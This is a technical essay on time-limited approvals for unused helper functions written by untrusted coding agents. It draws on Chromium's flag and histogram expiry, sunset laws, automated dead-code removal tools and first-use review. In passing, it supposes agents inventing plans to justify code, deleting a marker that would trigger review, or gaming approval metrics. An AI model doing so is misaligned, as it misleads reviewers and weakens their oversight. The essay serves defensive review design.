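Chromium's list of flags that are allowed to never expire grew from 122 names at milestone 113 to 162 in a later copy, even though some names were removed. Flags on the list can still have an ordinary expiry date, so the increase doesn't prove that the browser has 40 more permanent flags. But an exemption list needs its own reviews, or it will slowly fill with the code that the sunset rule was supposed to remove.

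The bigger weakness is that owners can move the ordinary dates. In their older guide, ellyjones and avi tell developers that "you can always adjust it later", and in the newer one they add that owners may leave themselves "lots of slack". They allow this deliberately, because the aim is to clear out abandoned flags and they don't think it matters much whether that takes one milestone or five. Owners lose the flags they forget about, but they can keep a flag by editing a number, so one that would never qualify for the exemption list can stay for years if its owner keeps postponing the date.

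This works fairly well among colleagues because someone has to care enough to make the edit. It gives much less protection against an untrusted generator, so a team that copies Chromium's milestones should keep the dates in its protected approval records and limit how often anyone can change them.

### How Chromium's usage metrics expire

The other kind of code that expires in Chromium records usage metrics, which the project calls histograms. A histogram might count how often people open a bookmark from the new-tab page. Browsers send in the counts, and developers view the totals on a dashboard. An expired histogram no longer appears there, so the code that records it serves no purpose, and developers are supposed to remove it.

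Chromium's *Histogram Guidelines* require every histogram to have an expiry date or milestone. The advice on choosing one is stricter than the advice for flags:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Not in use, but might be useful in the far future | Remove it |
| Not in use, but might be useful in the near future | Set a date about 3 months ahead |
| New, and meant for judging a feature launch | Match the expected launch date |
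| New, and useful for an indefinite time | Set a date up to a year ahead |
| New, and supposedly needed forever | Set a date anyway; new histograms can never be permanent |

The first two rows closely match an agent's claim for `export_archive()`. "Scheduled backups next quarter" would get about three months, and "might be handy for backups someday" would get none. The reason for the last row is that most new histograms turn out not to measure what their developers wanted, either because of a bug or because ideas about what to measure have changed. The same reason applies to unused functions. An older histogram can become permanent, but only after a separate review and with a written reason.

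Owners mostly don't have to renew histograms themselves, because every Tuesday a bot checks which ones people have accessed and moves their expiry to six months from that day. One run, Chromium's *Delay expiry of frequently used histograms*, extended 1,512 histograms that people had accessed often in the previous 180 days and that would otherwise have expired between February and April 2025. Two other Chromium runs extended 124 histograms due to expire between July and September 2025 and 474 due to expire between August and November.

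A metric can be worth renewing even if nobody opens its dashboard page, because an automatic alert may depend on it. In Chromium's *Delay expiry of histograms causing alerts*, the bot extended the expiry dates of 55 histograms that had triggered alerts in the previous 180 days. If the bot had used only page views, some of those alerts might have stopped working.

The bot's standard for frequent use has become very low. Under an older version of the guidelines, Chromium renewed the 80 percent of histograms that people accessed most, and the figure is now 99 percent. At that level almost any access is enough, including a single look by someone who was only browsing. The bot still works well for finding histograms that nobody opens, but it doesn't measure whether people learn anything from the ones they do open.

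The bot checks whether anyone reads the results. The recording code may run every day in every copy of the browser to collect a number that no one has looked at since last year, so a tool that only checked whether the code runs would keep renewing it.

### Renewal by explanation and renewal by evidence

When the bot finds no use, a histogram's owner can still argue for keeping it, as in a case from Chromium's issue tracker (2022). On 15 November 2022, a robot reported seven expired metrics about the browser's crash reporter. One had expired in August 2021, and the code for all seven was still there. The owners could confirm the removal or mark the metrics as intentionally expired, which would keep the code without collecting the data. If no owner responded for about two weeks, the metrics would go onto a clean-up list.

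The next day, a developer marked the metrics as intentionally expired. This ended the matter without setting a new date, so the code could have stayed indefinitely. On 1 January another developer wrote that he used the metrics occasionally and thought they should all be permanent. Three days later he restored most of them, explaining that nobody can know in advance when a problem will require them.

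That argument is better than it may sound, because if the browser isn't recording the data when a crash happens, nobody can collect it afterwards. In the formula, $R$ is very large, so even a small chance of use can justify keeping the code. The developer had also needed the metrics before.

The developer's general reason would fit almost any diagnostic code, including code that will never help anyone. In October 2023, nine months after the restoration, a colleague asked him about the one metric that was still expired, and he replied that he didn't think he looked at it. A record of which pages he had opened might have distinguished that metric from the others, which his general reason had not done.

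Usage records can also be incomplete. Developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once discussed setting expiry dates for metrics whose dashboard pages nobody had viewed for some months. One of them then pointed out that the dashboard had stopped sending its page views to the logging service after an earlier change, so pages that people had viewed could have appeared unused. Before a team lets code expire because a log is empty, it should confirm that the log was working, for example by finding an entry for something it knows people used.

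The two kinds of renewal lead to different results in these cases:

| Situation on the expiry date | Renewal by explanation | Renewal by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the code and nobody answers | Expires | Expires |
| Nobody needs the code, but someone gives a good reason | Renewed | Expires |
| People use the code every week, but the owner is away | Expires | Renewed |
| The code matters only in a rare failure | Renewed if the owner explains this | Expires, unless a deliberate test counts as evidence |
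| The usage log has stopped working | Not affected | Expires by mistake |

The second row matters most for an agent's code. An agent can write a convincing reason for renewal as easily as it wrote the original claim, so the reason adds almost nothing to the case for keeping the code. People can still explain the evidence, but their explanation shouldn't replace it.

To renew `export_archive()`, the team needs evidence of progress toward the named caller, such as a draft of the backup job that someone has worked on since the approval. Usage records can't provide that evidence, because a function without a caller has none. An open issue doesn't count as progress, because it was already open when the team approved the function.

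### What happened to sunset clauses in legislation

Legislatures have used expiry dates for much longer. Sunset provisions expire after a limited time unless someone extends them, and there is little empirical research on them, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. In US states, the term is typically four to twelve years, and legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct a review before it ends (Baugus and Bose, 2015). According to a Mercatus Center summary, several states let most of the statutes and agencies under review continue but changed many of them.

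Most of the renewed agencies may have been worth keeping, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews failed. But the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes a mixed record, with only marginal gains where there was no real chance of termination. It suggests that early reviews eliminated the weakest agencies, and then the others learned how to survive and the process became routine. This is an interpretation from an organisation that wants sunset laws revived. Gersen, a legal scholar, also sees a political "dark side" to temporary legislation, but recommends it as the normal approach in certain well-defined areas.

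Unlike unused helper functions, agencies have staff who can argue for them and duties that someone would have to take over, but routine renewal is a risk for both. If at each review the reviewers renew 90 percent of the helpers that will never gain a caller, those helpers last ten terms on average, or about two and a half years with 90-day terms. If the team allows only one renewal, they last at most 180 days.

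### A renewal policy for export_archive()

The team could add these lines to the approval record:

```yaml
renewal:
  requested_by: h.brandt
  decided_by: a maintainer other than h.brandt or p.nowak
  evidence: draft of nightly_backup.run that calls export_archive
  evidence_after: 2026-06-10
  maximum: 1
  granted: 0
  latest_end: 2026-10-30
  no_answer: expire
```

On 16 September, two weeks before the expiry date, the build opens an issue and assigns it to Brandt. If Brandt doesn't answer, the approval ends on 30 September. Brandt has to request a renewal personally, as with the original approval.

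A maintainer other than Brandt makes the decision. P. Nowak approved the function in June and knows its history, but may be reluctant to reverse that approval. In a team of three, Nowak may be the only other person available, and having Nowak decide is still better than letting Brandt decide alone.

The maintainer looks for a draft of `nightly_backup.run` that calls `export_archive()` and that Brandt has worked on since 10 June. The decision then depends on what is there:

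| What the maintainer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The team has merged the job, and it has run in production | No renewal needed; delete the record |
| Brandt has a working draft that calls the function | Renew until 30 October |
| REP-412 is open, but there is no draft | Let the approval expire |
| The draft sends backups straight to a storage service | End the approval now, because the plan no longer needs this function |
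| An agent wrote the draft, and Brandt hasn't adopted it | Let the approval expire |
| Brandt has left the team | Let it expire, unless a new owner already has a draft |

The formula roughly justifies requiring a draft. Suppose a working draft means a 40 percent chance that the job arrives within 30 days. Keeping the function then saves 24 minutes on average and takes 3. Without a draft, the chance might be 4 percent, so keeping the function would save only 2.4 minutes on average and still take 3. These figures are invented too, but the gap is wide enough that the team doesn't need precise ones.

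There is no second renewal. If the job still isn't ready on 30 October, the function is removed from the main codebase, and Brandt can keep a copy on the branch with the draft. When the job is finished, Brandt submits both together. This is very little extra work for Brandt, and it spares the team another argument about whether the job is nearly done.

The limit must apply to the function and its purpose, not to the record number. Otherwise the team could let UNUSED-7 expire, approve the same code as UNUSED-12 the next day, and restart the count. The build can compare the hash and issue number with those in expired records, but a small edit changes the hash and a new issue has a new number. So the person who approves a record should also search expired records for functions that do the same job.

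The team can adopt Chromium's condition that code must be in regular use for six months before it becomes permanent. This would exclude any function that has never run, including `export_archive()`. For error handlers and other recorded exceptions, the team can instead require a named owner to test the code once a year. If nobody runs the test, the exemption ends.

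## Removing unused code automatically

If nobody has drafted the backup job by 30 September, the approval for `export_archive()` ends. From 1 October, the build then fails on every patch, even those unrelated to backups, until someone removes the function. The team therefore needs the deletion ready that morning. A tool can prepare it because the approval record already lists the code.

### The deletion procedure

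1. **Confirm that the code is still unused.** An expired approval doesn't prove that nothing calls the function. The tool rebuilds the call graph from the current code and checks the production log for calls since June. If it finds a caller, it stops and passes the case to a person.
2. **Compute everything that must go with it.** The tool follows the calls out of `export_archive()` and keeps only the code that a production entry point also reaches. `pack_reports()` and `DiskChannel` go, while `deliver()` stays because the e-mail reports use it. The tests written for the three deleted pieces go too, along with any imports and registry entries that only they needed.
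3. **Generate the deletion.** It should be a patch of its own, because a developer who later undoes a mixed patch would also undo the unrelated work in it.
4. **Build and test what remains.** In a compiled language, a forgotten reference usually breaks the build. Python reports a missing function only when the program reaches the call, so the team should also run a checker for undefined names.
5. **Notify the owner.** H. Brandt gets a message saying what the tool will delete, why, when, and how to get it back.
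6. **Merge the patch and close the record.**
7. **Keep a route back.** The closed record stores the identifier of the deletion, so that anyone who needs the function can find it in the version history.

Removing a larger feature takes several patches in a fixed order. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes how engineers delete a product's mobile code first, then the server interface it called, then the logic behind that interface, and finally the stored data. If they deleted the data first, the remaining code could write new data that they would also have to delete.

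### Google's Sensenmann

Google has automated much of this work with Sensenmann, which Norman described on the company's testing blog in 2023. The project began at a hackathon in Zürich, and its name is German for "Grim Reaper".

Sensenmann starts from Google's build system, which records what every program, library and test depends on. A library that no program includes is a candidate for deletion. Programs need different evidence, because a useful program may have nothing that depends on it. Google's internal programs therefore write a log entry each time they run.

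In Norman's example, two programs share one library, and each also has a private library. The first program is in use, but the second last ran over a year ago. Sensenmann marks the first program and everything it depends on as live, and proposes deleting the second program and its private library in a single change.

Tests make this harder. The test system keeps running a library's test even if no program has used the library for years. If Sensenmann counted those runs as use, it could never delete a library that has a test. Each test already links to its library, so Sensenmann adds a link from the library back to the test. The two then form a strongly connected component, a group in which every member leads to every other. Sensenmann finds these groups with Tarjan's algorithm and keeps or deletes each one as a whole.

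Sensenmann still has to determine which library a test belongs to. Norman gives two examples. One test compresses data and then decompresses it, so it tests both a compressor and a decompressor. The other tests a web server and uses a URL encoder only for support. In the graph, each test depends on two libraries, but the first belongs with both and the second only with the web server. Sensenmann picks the library whose name is closest to the test's name. Engineers can also mark a library as test-only. Norman thinks coverage data might settle the first case, but the team hadn't tried it.

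Some programs must stay even though no log records them running, such as examples of how to use an interface or programs that run where Google can't collect logs. Engineers put these on a blocklist, which also saves their owners from repeated deletion requests. If the generator is untrusted, a person should control that list, as with the detector's exclusions.

Each deletion goes to a reviewer, who may have written the code. Norman considers the messages to reviewers as important as the engineering. The description of the change has to be short enough that people read it but complete enough that they can judge the deletion. Linked pages remind them that version control can undo the deletion and explain what to do if the deletion is wrong. Feedback is more often negative than positive, and the team uses it to improve the system.

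In 2023 Sensenmann was submitting over 1,000 deletion changes a week and had deleted nearly 5 percent of all C++ code at Google. Norman cites an estimate that it had paid for itself tens of times over. He doesn't give the share of proposals that reviewers rejected, so these figures don't show how accurate it was. Sensenmann works on whole programs and libraries, so it would leave `export_archive()` in place if the rest of its library were in use.

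### Meta's SCARF

Meta's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework, or SCARF, works on individual functions, classes and variables, so it could single out `export_archive()`. Meta builds a dependency graph from its compilers' output and adds evidence from production, such as which web addresses receive requests. In one example, a table in the code connects the address `/photos/` to the class `PhotosController`. Static analysis alone would count the class as used because the table refers to it. If the logs show no requests for that address, SCARF can delete the table entry and then the class.

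An early version of SCARF looked for functions that nothing referred to, so it missed dead functions that call each other. When Meta switched to analysing the whole graph, SCARF removed nearly 50 percent more dead code from one of the company's largest codebases. SCARF also searches the source text for names, in case a program builds a call from a string. A stray mention of a name can therefore keep dead code from being removed, but Meta considers that less serious than deleting live code.

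Engineers review SCARF's changes, except in some languages where Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge them without human approval. Some wrong deletions have reached production after SCARF analyzed a dynamic reference incorrectly, though Meta doesn't say how many.

Meta's publications disagree about how long SCARF took to delete roughly 100 million lines of code. According to *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), it deleted over 104 million lines of code and data across 12.8 million assets "in the last year alone". Meta's blog posts from the same year also give one year for the data, but say that the first 100 million lines took five years and over 370,000 changes. The longer period seems more likely, because two posts give it and the paper's abstract may have merged the two periods.

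### Uber's Piranha

Piranha removes feature flags that no longer serve a purpose, along with the code they switched off. As Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020) explains, the tool needs the flag's name, its final value and its author. It replaces each check of the flag with the final value and simplifies the code around it. If the reporting service's `new_layout` flag were permanently on, the same method would turn the function shown at the start into this:

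```python
def monthly_report(rows):
    return render_v2(rows)
```

The tool removed the `if`, the old `render(rows)` call and the unreachable `print`. If someone gave it the wrong final value, it would keep the old layout and delete the new one.

Uber decided against a complete analysis of which code becomes unreachable, because it would have taken a lot of engineering work for an uncertain benefit. Piranha handles the patterns that Uber's developers commonly used and skips flags that hold numbers or text. A weekly job picks flags that nobody has modified for a set time, such as eight weeks, and sends each deletion to the flag's author. A bot reminds authors who don't respond.

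By 2020 Piranha had removed about 2,000 flags. An earlier count, up to May 2019, covered 1,381 flags. Developers merged 65 percent of those changes as generated and dealt with over 88 percent in total.

### AI agents that delete code

Sensenmann, SCARF and Piranha were built before coding agents were common, and newer systems give more of the work to a language model. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, describe RACER, an agent at Meta whose tasks include removing dead C++ code. Static analysis chooses the code, the agent writes the change, and a person reviews it. They report that the agent can produce more changes than reviewers can handle, a problem they call the "wall of diffs".

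*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions. These figures include lint fixes, migrations and other tasks, so the rate for deletions alone could be quite different. Removing dead code is also a small part of Meta's work. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.26 percent of code changes had "remove", "delete" or "unneeded" in their titles or tags, but only 0.52 percent had "dead".

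*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has over 56,000 feature flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026. Piranha didn't suit DoorDash because a flag's name, the function that reads it and the code that depends on it are usually in three different files. In DoorDash's system, one LLM agent looks up the flag's live value and finds the references to the flag, an engineer confirms the value, and a second agent edits the code.

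Of the 50 most recent removals, engineers accepted 31 as submitted and 14 after minor fixes. The other five needed significant corrections because the agent had removed most of the dead code but missed a link or two in a long chain of calls. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 changes. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000. The internal estimate for engineering time was one to two hours per flag.

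Agents seem to be worse at deleting code than these results suggest. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 real edits that consist only of deletions. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, failed 21 percent of them. Most models failed mainly by leaving some of the code in place. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 26 percent, and when given the exact lines to delete it still failed 19.5 percent, now mostly by deleting too much or adding code. Opus 4.8, also given the exact lines, succeeded on 97.7 percent of a subset of 173 tasks.

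The researchers chose hard edits, each with at least three separate places to cut, so removing one function should be easier. Newer models may also do better. But ordinary tests won't reliably catch an incomplete deletion. In a separate experiment with 34 repair tasks, four models passed the original tests in 63.2 percent of attempts. With an added check that the obsolete code was gone, the figure fell to 41.9 percent. The original tests still passed because the leftover code didn't change the behaviour they checked. After a deletion, the team should run the tests, search for the removed names and run the detector again.

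### Consent and deletion by default

Piranha prompts the flag's author, and nothing happens until the author acts. Google once handled broken code in a similar way. *Searching for Build Debt* (Morgenthaler, Gridnev and colleagues, around 2012) explains that Google could delete a library or program that had failed to build for at least 90 days, but only after the project's owner had reviewed the change. The paper presents that review as the last protection against a tool deleting large amounts of live code.

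SCARF treats unused data differently from unused code. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) says that SCARF notifies the responsible team but doesn't wait for a reply. After a set time, it blocks all reads and writes to the data, which shows what would break without it. If nobody objects during a further waiting period, SCARF deletes the data. Backups give some protection for a while afterward.

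A sunset rule has to remove code if its owner doesn't respond. If removal needed Brandt's consent, `export_archive()` could stay for years because Brandt was busy or had left, and a made-up claim of future use would keep the function indefinitely as long as nobody answered an e-mail. Deletion by default only stops the owner from blocking the patch by withholding consent. Someone else, or a strict automatic check, still has to approve it, and Brandt can still stop it by showing that something uses the function.

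Requiring engineers' consent prevents some mistakes that deletion by default would allow. Morgenthaler and colleagues looked for command-line flags that had held the same value for a year and found 150,000 candidates. Engineers checked about 6,000 of them, judged about 60 percent to be "not dead", and removed 2,300. If Google had deleted flags by default and nobody had checked those 6,000, it would have removed about 3,600 that engineers wanted to keep. Some of those engineers may have been overly cautious, and a flag's constant value is weaker evidence of unused code than a function's lack of callers. Still, a detector this inaccurate shouldn't be used to delete code by default.

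A team can work out how accurate its detector needs to be. Let $f$ be the share of flagged functions that are really in use, $D$ the cost of deleting one of those, and $k$ the monthly upkeep of an unused function. Deleting a flagged function has an expected cost of $fD$, and keeping it for $m$ months has an expected cost of $(1-f)km$. Deletion is cheaper if the function would otherwise stay for longer than

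$$m = \frac{fD}{(1-f)\,k}$$

Here are the results with the earlier upkeep of 3 minutes a month and two invented costs for a wrong deletion:

| Share of flagged functions in use | Break-even if a mistake takes 3 hours to fix | If it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 16%, as with the DCF tool | 11 months | 2 months |
| 60%, as with Google's flags | 7.5 years | 15 months |

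Unused code can easily stay for a year, so deletion by default is reasonable in the first two rows, especially if mistakes are quick to fix. The table doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can fix. If a deleted function was the only thing saving a record that changes every day, restoring the function won't bring back the days it missed. A person should confirm such deletions, as well as deletions of the recorded exceptions, such as error handlers.

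Staged removal lowers $D$. For data, the blocked period matters because deletion may be final. Code is easier to restore, so the stages mainly help the team notice a mistake quickly and find its cause. The team can delete the function in a test environment first, or replace it in production with a short stub that raises an error identifying the deletion. It could also remove the code from one server first, but must then check that all the servers match afterward, which Knight Capital failed to do.

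### Checking the deleting tool

If the untrusted generator writes the deletion, the team has another untrusted patch to check. A patch titled "remove unused export code" can also remove an access check or a test that somebody needs, and reviewers may read deletions less carefully than additions. The models in *DCE-LLM* explain each piece of dead code they find, which may save reviewers time, but reviewers still need to check those explanations like any other claim from the generator.

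Adams and colleagues explain that if a tool is deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules and always makes the same change to the same code, Meta's engineers can approve it once and then accept its changes without reviewing each one. If a language model generates the changes, each one goes through its own risk assessment and automated review. To qualify for automatic merging, a RACER task type must also have had no production incidents in the past 60 days, and each type has a daily limit.

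For `export_archive()`, the team doesn't need a language model. The record lists three complete definitions, and a short deterministic program can find where each one starts and ends and cut it out. An agent may write that program, and a person then reviews one small program instead of every deletion it makes. The program should only have permission to propose deletions and insert a fixed stub.

Agents are more useful when the dead code is mixed with live code, as in DoorDash's long call chains. A deterministic checker can still limit what the agent's patch may do:

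- Every definition it removes is in the expired record or is a test of something in the record.
- The rest of the program is unchanged, apart from imports and references that only the removed code needed.
- It adds no code except the stub.
- It doesn't touch other approval records or the detector's exclusions.
- Tests still cover the remaining code as well as they did before.

These conditions resemble the ones Ebrahimi and colleagues used to score their benchmark, which also accepted an edit only if the target was gone and the surrounding code was intact. If a live function passes an argument that only the dead code needed, removing the argument changes the live function, so the second condition fails and a person has to review the patch.

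The last condition matters because one test can cover both dead and live code. Suppose `test_disk_delivery` checks `deliver()` by sending a file through `DiskChannel`. Deleting the test along with `DiskChannel` may leave part of `deliver()` untested, so the agent should instead rewrite the test to use the e-mail channel, in a separate patch. The build should measure coverage rather than rely on the agent's calculation. DoorDash told its agents to reach 95 percent coverage of the lines they changed, but they sometimes miscalculated it, and the automated build at first rejected six of the 50 changes for this reason.

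### Removing export_archive() and restoring it

On the morning of 1 October, the tool finds no path to `export_archive()` in the call graph, no entry in the production log, and no other mention of its name in the source. It generates a patch that deletes `pack_reports()`, `DiskChannel` and the tests, and replaces the function with a stub:

```python
def export_archive(dest):
    raise RuntimeError("Removed 1 October 2026, see UNUSED-7")
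```

The stub is also an unused function, so the patch includes a record for it that ends on 1 November, which leaves enough time for any monthly job to run once. The remaining tests pass, Brandt gets the message and doesn't reply, and a maintainer approves the patch.

On 15 October a scheduled job fails with the stub's error. An operator had added the job to a server's configuration on 21 September, to bundle stored reports for the company's auditors on the 15th of each month. The program uses reflection to find the function from the word `archive` in that configuration, so neither the call graph nor a search for the function's full name revealed the job. The production log was empty because the job had not yet run.

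The error, unlike the e-mails that Knight's staff didn't review, sets off an alert and leads the developer on duty to UNUSED-7 and the deletion. The developer prepares a patch that restores the three definitions and their tests. The build confirms that the restored code has the same hash as the version the team approved in June. It also runs the tests, because someone may have changed `deliver()` since the deletion. After the merge, the developer reruns the job. The service still has the reports, so the auditors get them a few hours late.

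The restored function needs a new approval record because the old one covered only backups and has expired. The team writes one that names the audit job as the caller and expires in 14 days, since the mistake is not a reason to keep the function indefinitely. By then, a reviewer has to examine the function together with that job, or the team has to give the auditors their reports some other way.

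The reporting team also fixes the detector by including the server configuration in the call graph, much as Meta uses the false alarms its reviewers catch to improve SCARF's analysis. The team then adds a similar job to the detector's test cases to confirm that the tool finds it.

If the operator had never added the job, the tool would have deleted the stub on 1 November. Brandt could still have taken the function from the version history in December and submitted it with a finished backup job. An agent with access to the repository could find the old code too, but the build would reject that code unless it had a caller or a new approval record.

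## Checking dormant code at its first use and measuring the rule

The approval for `export_archive()` runs from 10 June to 30 September. The expiry date limits how long the function can stay unused, but somebody can still submit a patch that calls it before then. That patch may add only one line, and checking the patch alone can miss what the new line and the old function do together. The team therefore needs a first-use review, which covers both the function and its first caller.

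### How a first-use review works

1. On every patch, the build compares the call graph before and after. If code in an approval record has become reachable, the patch goes to first-use review.
2. A tool lists all the new callers and compares them with the record's `named_use` field.
3. The reviewer gets one diff that contains the caller and the whole helper.
4. The reviewer checks the security policy against what the two do together.
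5. If they match the named use, the team merges the patch and closes the record after the first successful run in production. If they don't, the approval is void, and the author has to justify the function and its caller as new code.

For the first step, some compilers offer a warning that takes little effort to set up. A Rust programmer can write `#[expect(dead_code)]` above an unused function. Rust's *Diagnostic attributes* explains that this suppresses the usual warning but produces a different one if the expected problem is absent, which happens here once something calls the function. An agent could delete the attribute in the same patch that adds the call, so the team shouldn't rely on it alone. Some tools' call graphs also miss calls made through reflection. To catch those, the team can make the approved helper raise an error whenever it runs in production, then remove the error when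 the review is complete.

The second step needs a complete list of callers, which some tools don't give by default. According to the manual for Go's `deadcode` (The Go Authors, 2023), the option for tracing a live function prints just one path from `main()`. If a patch added both the backup job and another caller, the output might show only the backup job. The analysis also covers one build configuration at a time, so a team that ships for several operating systems has to repeat it for each.

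A compiler check can enforce part of the comparison. Error Prone, a bug checker for Java, has an annotation, `@RestrictedApi`, that forbids calls to a method except from permitted callers, so that someone reviews each use separately. Error Prone's *Annotation Type RestrictedApi* describes permitting a caller by its file path or by an annotation on the calling method or class. A file path is looser because it also permits code added to the file later. Developers can switch the check off for false positives, so a person should approve any patch that does this or adds a permitted caller.

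A tool can build the combined diff by comparing the patched program with a temporary copy of the main code that omits the approved definitions. The helper then appears as new code beside its caller. The tool should also list any changes since June to shared code that the helper calls, such as `deliver()`.

The combined diff also helps with security scanners. GitHub announced in *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023) that its scanner would show only alerts on lines changed in the pull request. This spares developers irrelevant warnings, but a known flaw in `export_archive()` would not appear on a patch that only calls the function. The full list of alerts for the branch is on a separate page, according to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*, and the reviewer should open that page when the code is first used.

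In June the reviewer could only ask what the function could do. Now that it has a caller, the reviewer can also ask what data goes in, who receives the result and how often this happens. According to GitHub, its CodeQL tool can show the path from where untrusted data enters a program to the code that uses it. If the function came with a formal proof, somebody now has to show that the caller meets the proof's assumptions.

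### export_archive() with two different callers

Suppose H. Brandt submits the promised backup job in August. In the same week, another team asks an agent for a page where customers can download their reports, and the agent finds `export_archive()` and uses it:

```python
# nightly_backup.py, the named caller
def run():
    export_archive("/srv/backups/reports/" + today())

# customer_page.py, an unrelated caller
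def download_reports(request):
    path = "/srv/backups/reports/" + new_name()
    export_archive(path)
    return send_file(path)
```

| What the reviewer checks | `nightly_backup.run` | `download_reports` |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the named caller? | Yes | No |
| Does the helper's hash match? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the helper write only to the backup directory? | Yes | Yes |
| Which reports go into the archive? | All of them, as REP-412 asks | All of them, including other customers' |
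| Who receives it? | Staff who restore backups | Whoever clicks the button |

`pack_reports()` collects all stored reports because a backup needs them, so the download page would send each customer everybody else's reports too. The page passes every check on the helper itself, and the patch alone looks like sensible reuse of an existing function, so an honest agent could easily make this mistake. The mismatch between the backup and the download page voids the approval, and the agent should write a function that packs one customer's reports. If the team rejects the patch, the approved code hasn't changed, and an approver can reinstate Brandt's record with its original date.

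The backup job is the right caller, but it still needs the review. The reviewer reads the job and the code it calls together, and notices that the job adds an archive every night and nothing deletes one. If the disk holds 40 archives, the backups will stop after 40 nights. Nobody could have seen this in June, when there was no schedule. Brandt adds a step that deletes archives older than 30 days, the team merges the patch, and the record closes after the first night's run.

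### Problems that need other checks

Code that runs as soon as the team merges it never has an approval record. If the agent's date fix itself copied reports to the wrong place, it would do so the day the team merged it, and the list of unused functions would be empty. For such code, the team needs an ordinary security review of the whole patch, tests that the agent didn't write, and a production account with as few permissions as the program needs.

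A live function can also contain a branch that never runs. The detector counts `deliver()` as used even if one of its branches has sat unused for years. Branch coverage, which records the branches that tests execute, can reveal the ones they miss, and someone then has to explain each one. NASA's guidance for safety-critical software lists four explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code, or deactivated code. Each calls for a different response. If a branch has no requirement, the team should delete it or find out who needs it, because a test written just to raise coverage would hide the fact that nobody has explained why the branch exists.

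Configuration and data can change what a program does without any new caller. Cloudflare (2025), which carries web traffic for other companies, describes an outage that began when it switched off an internal testing tool. Engineers used a kill switch they had used before, but never on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code looked for a result that didn't exist. That error had been in the code for many years. The configuration system sent the change to all servers within seconds, so the outage affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the company's HTTP traffic. It lasted roughly 25 minutes.

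Google had a similar failure in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a new quota check had rolled out region by region without trouble. The code that later failed could run only after a particular policy change, so it never ran during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered it.

In both cases a careful rollout of the code would not have been enough, because the trigger was a setting or a piece of data. Teams need to validate changes to settings and data, release them to a few servers first, and stop the release automatically if errors rise. Cloudflare has since reported completing its work on safer configuration changes. A type checker can also help. The same error did not occur in Cloudflare's newer software, which is written in Rust.

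Limits on what a running program may do also catch failures that nobody predicted. The SEC found that Knight Capital had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. One of Knight's accounts had a $2 million position limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. The reporting service could cap the number of reports it sends per hour and block the rest until someone has checked them.

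### How many unused helpers remain

Suppose coding agents at a larger company add 40 approved but unused helpers a week, with a limit of 60 days. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, explain a formula that gives the number waiting at any time:

$$L = \lambda W$$

$L$ is the average number of items in a system, $\lambda$ is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and $W$ is the average time each item stays. Their example is a woman whose wine rack holds 160 bottles on average. She buys 96 bottles a year, so a bottle stays on average for 160/96, or about 1.67, years. She can work this out without writing dates on the bottles.

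For the helpers, $\lambda$ is 40 a week and $W$ is at most 60/7 weeks:

$$L \le 40 \times \frac{60}{7} \approx 343$$

The actual number of waiting helpers should be below the ceiling, because helpers that gain a caller leave early. With the invented rates from the expiry calculation, the average wait is about 51 days, so about 290 helpers would be waiting. Renewals raise the ceiling to 386 if a quarter of the helpers get 30 extra days, because the average wait could then reach 67.5 days.

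If no dormant code were removed and none gained a caller, 40 new pieces a week would add up to 2,080 after a year (40 × 52) and 4,160 after two. Little's law doesn't apply here because it requires a steady state, and this number keeps growing. For the same reason, the law is a poor guide during the first 60 days of a new rule or just after a burst of new code.

The team can also use the formula to check its records. If the detector finds 500 unused helpers and 40 still arrive each week, the average stay is 12.5 weeks, or about 88 days. The average can't be that long under a 60-day limit without renewals, so some helpers must be missing from the records or staying after they expire. The count doesn't show how dangerous the helpers are.

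### Four measures and how people can distort them

The example below follows 1,000 approvals until all have ended, using the same invented rates. By day 60, 240 helpers gain their named caller. The team renews approval for 38 of the other 760, and ten of those 38 then gain their caller.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share fulfilled | Approvals whose named caller ran in production before they ended, out of all approvals | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |
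| Renewal rate | Renewals granted, out of approvals that reached their date without a caller | 38 of 760, or 5% |
| Share of wrong deletions | Deleted helpers that turned out to be in use, out of all deleted | 30 of 750, or 4% |
| Median time dormant | Age by which half the helpers have gained their caller or left the codebase | 60 days |

If only a low share of approved functions get their claimed use, that suggests the agent invents plans, the company often drops its plans, or reviewers approve too easily. The agent could raise the share by naming a use so broad that any caller fits, or by adding a caller that runs once and does nothing useful. A hurried team could leave failed approvals out of the count. So the total should come from a log that nobody can edit, and someone should check that each caller still runs a month later. The share can also fall for a good reason, because developers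 who learn to submit a function and its caller together will request approval mainly for less certain plans.

When the renewal rate is high, either the terms are too short or renewal has become routine. The team can tell which by checking how many renewed helpers later gained their expected caller. In the example, 10 of 38 did. If almost none had, the renewals would only have delayed removal. A team can get a renewal rate of zero by giving every helper a year at the start, so it should publish the average first term beside the rate.

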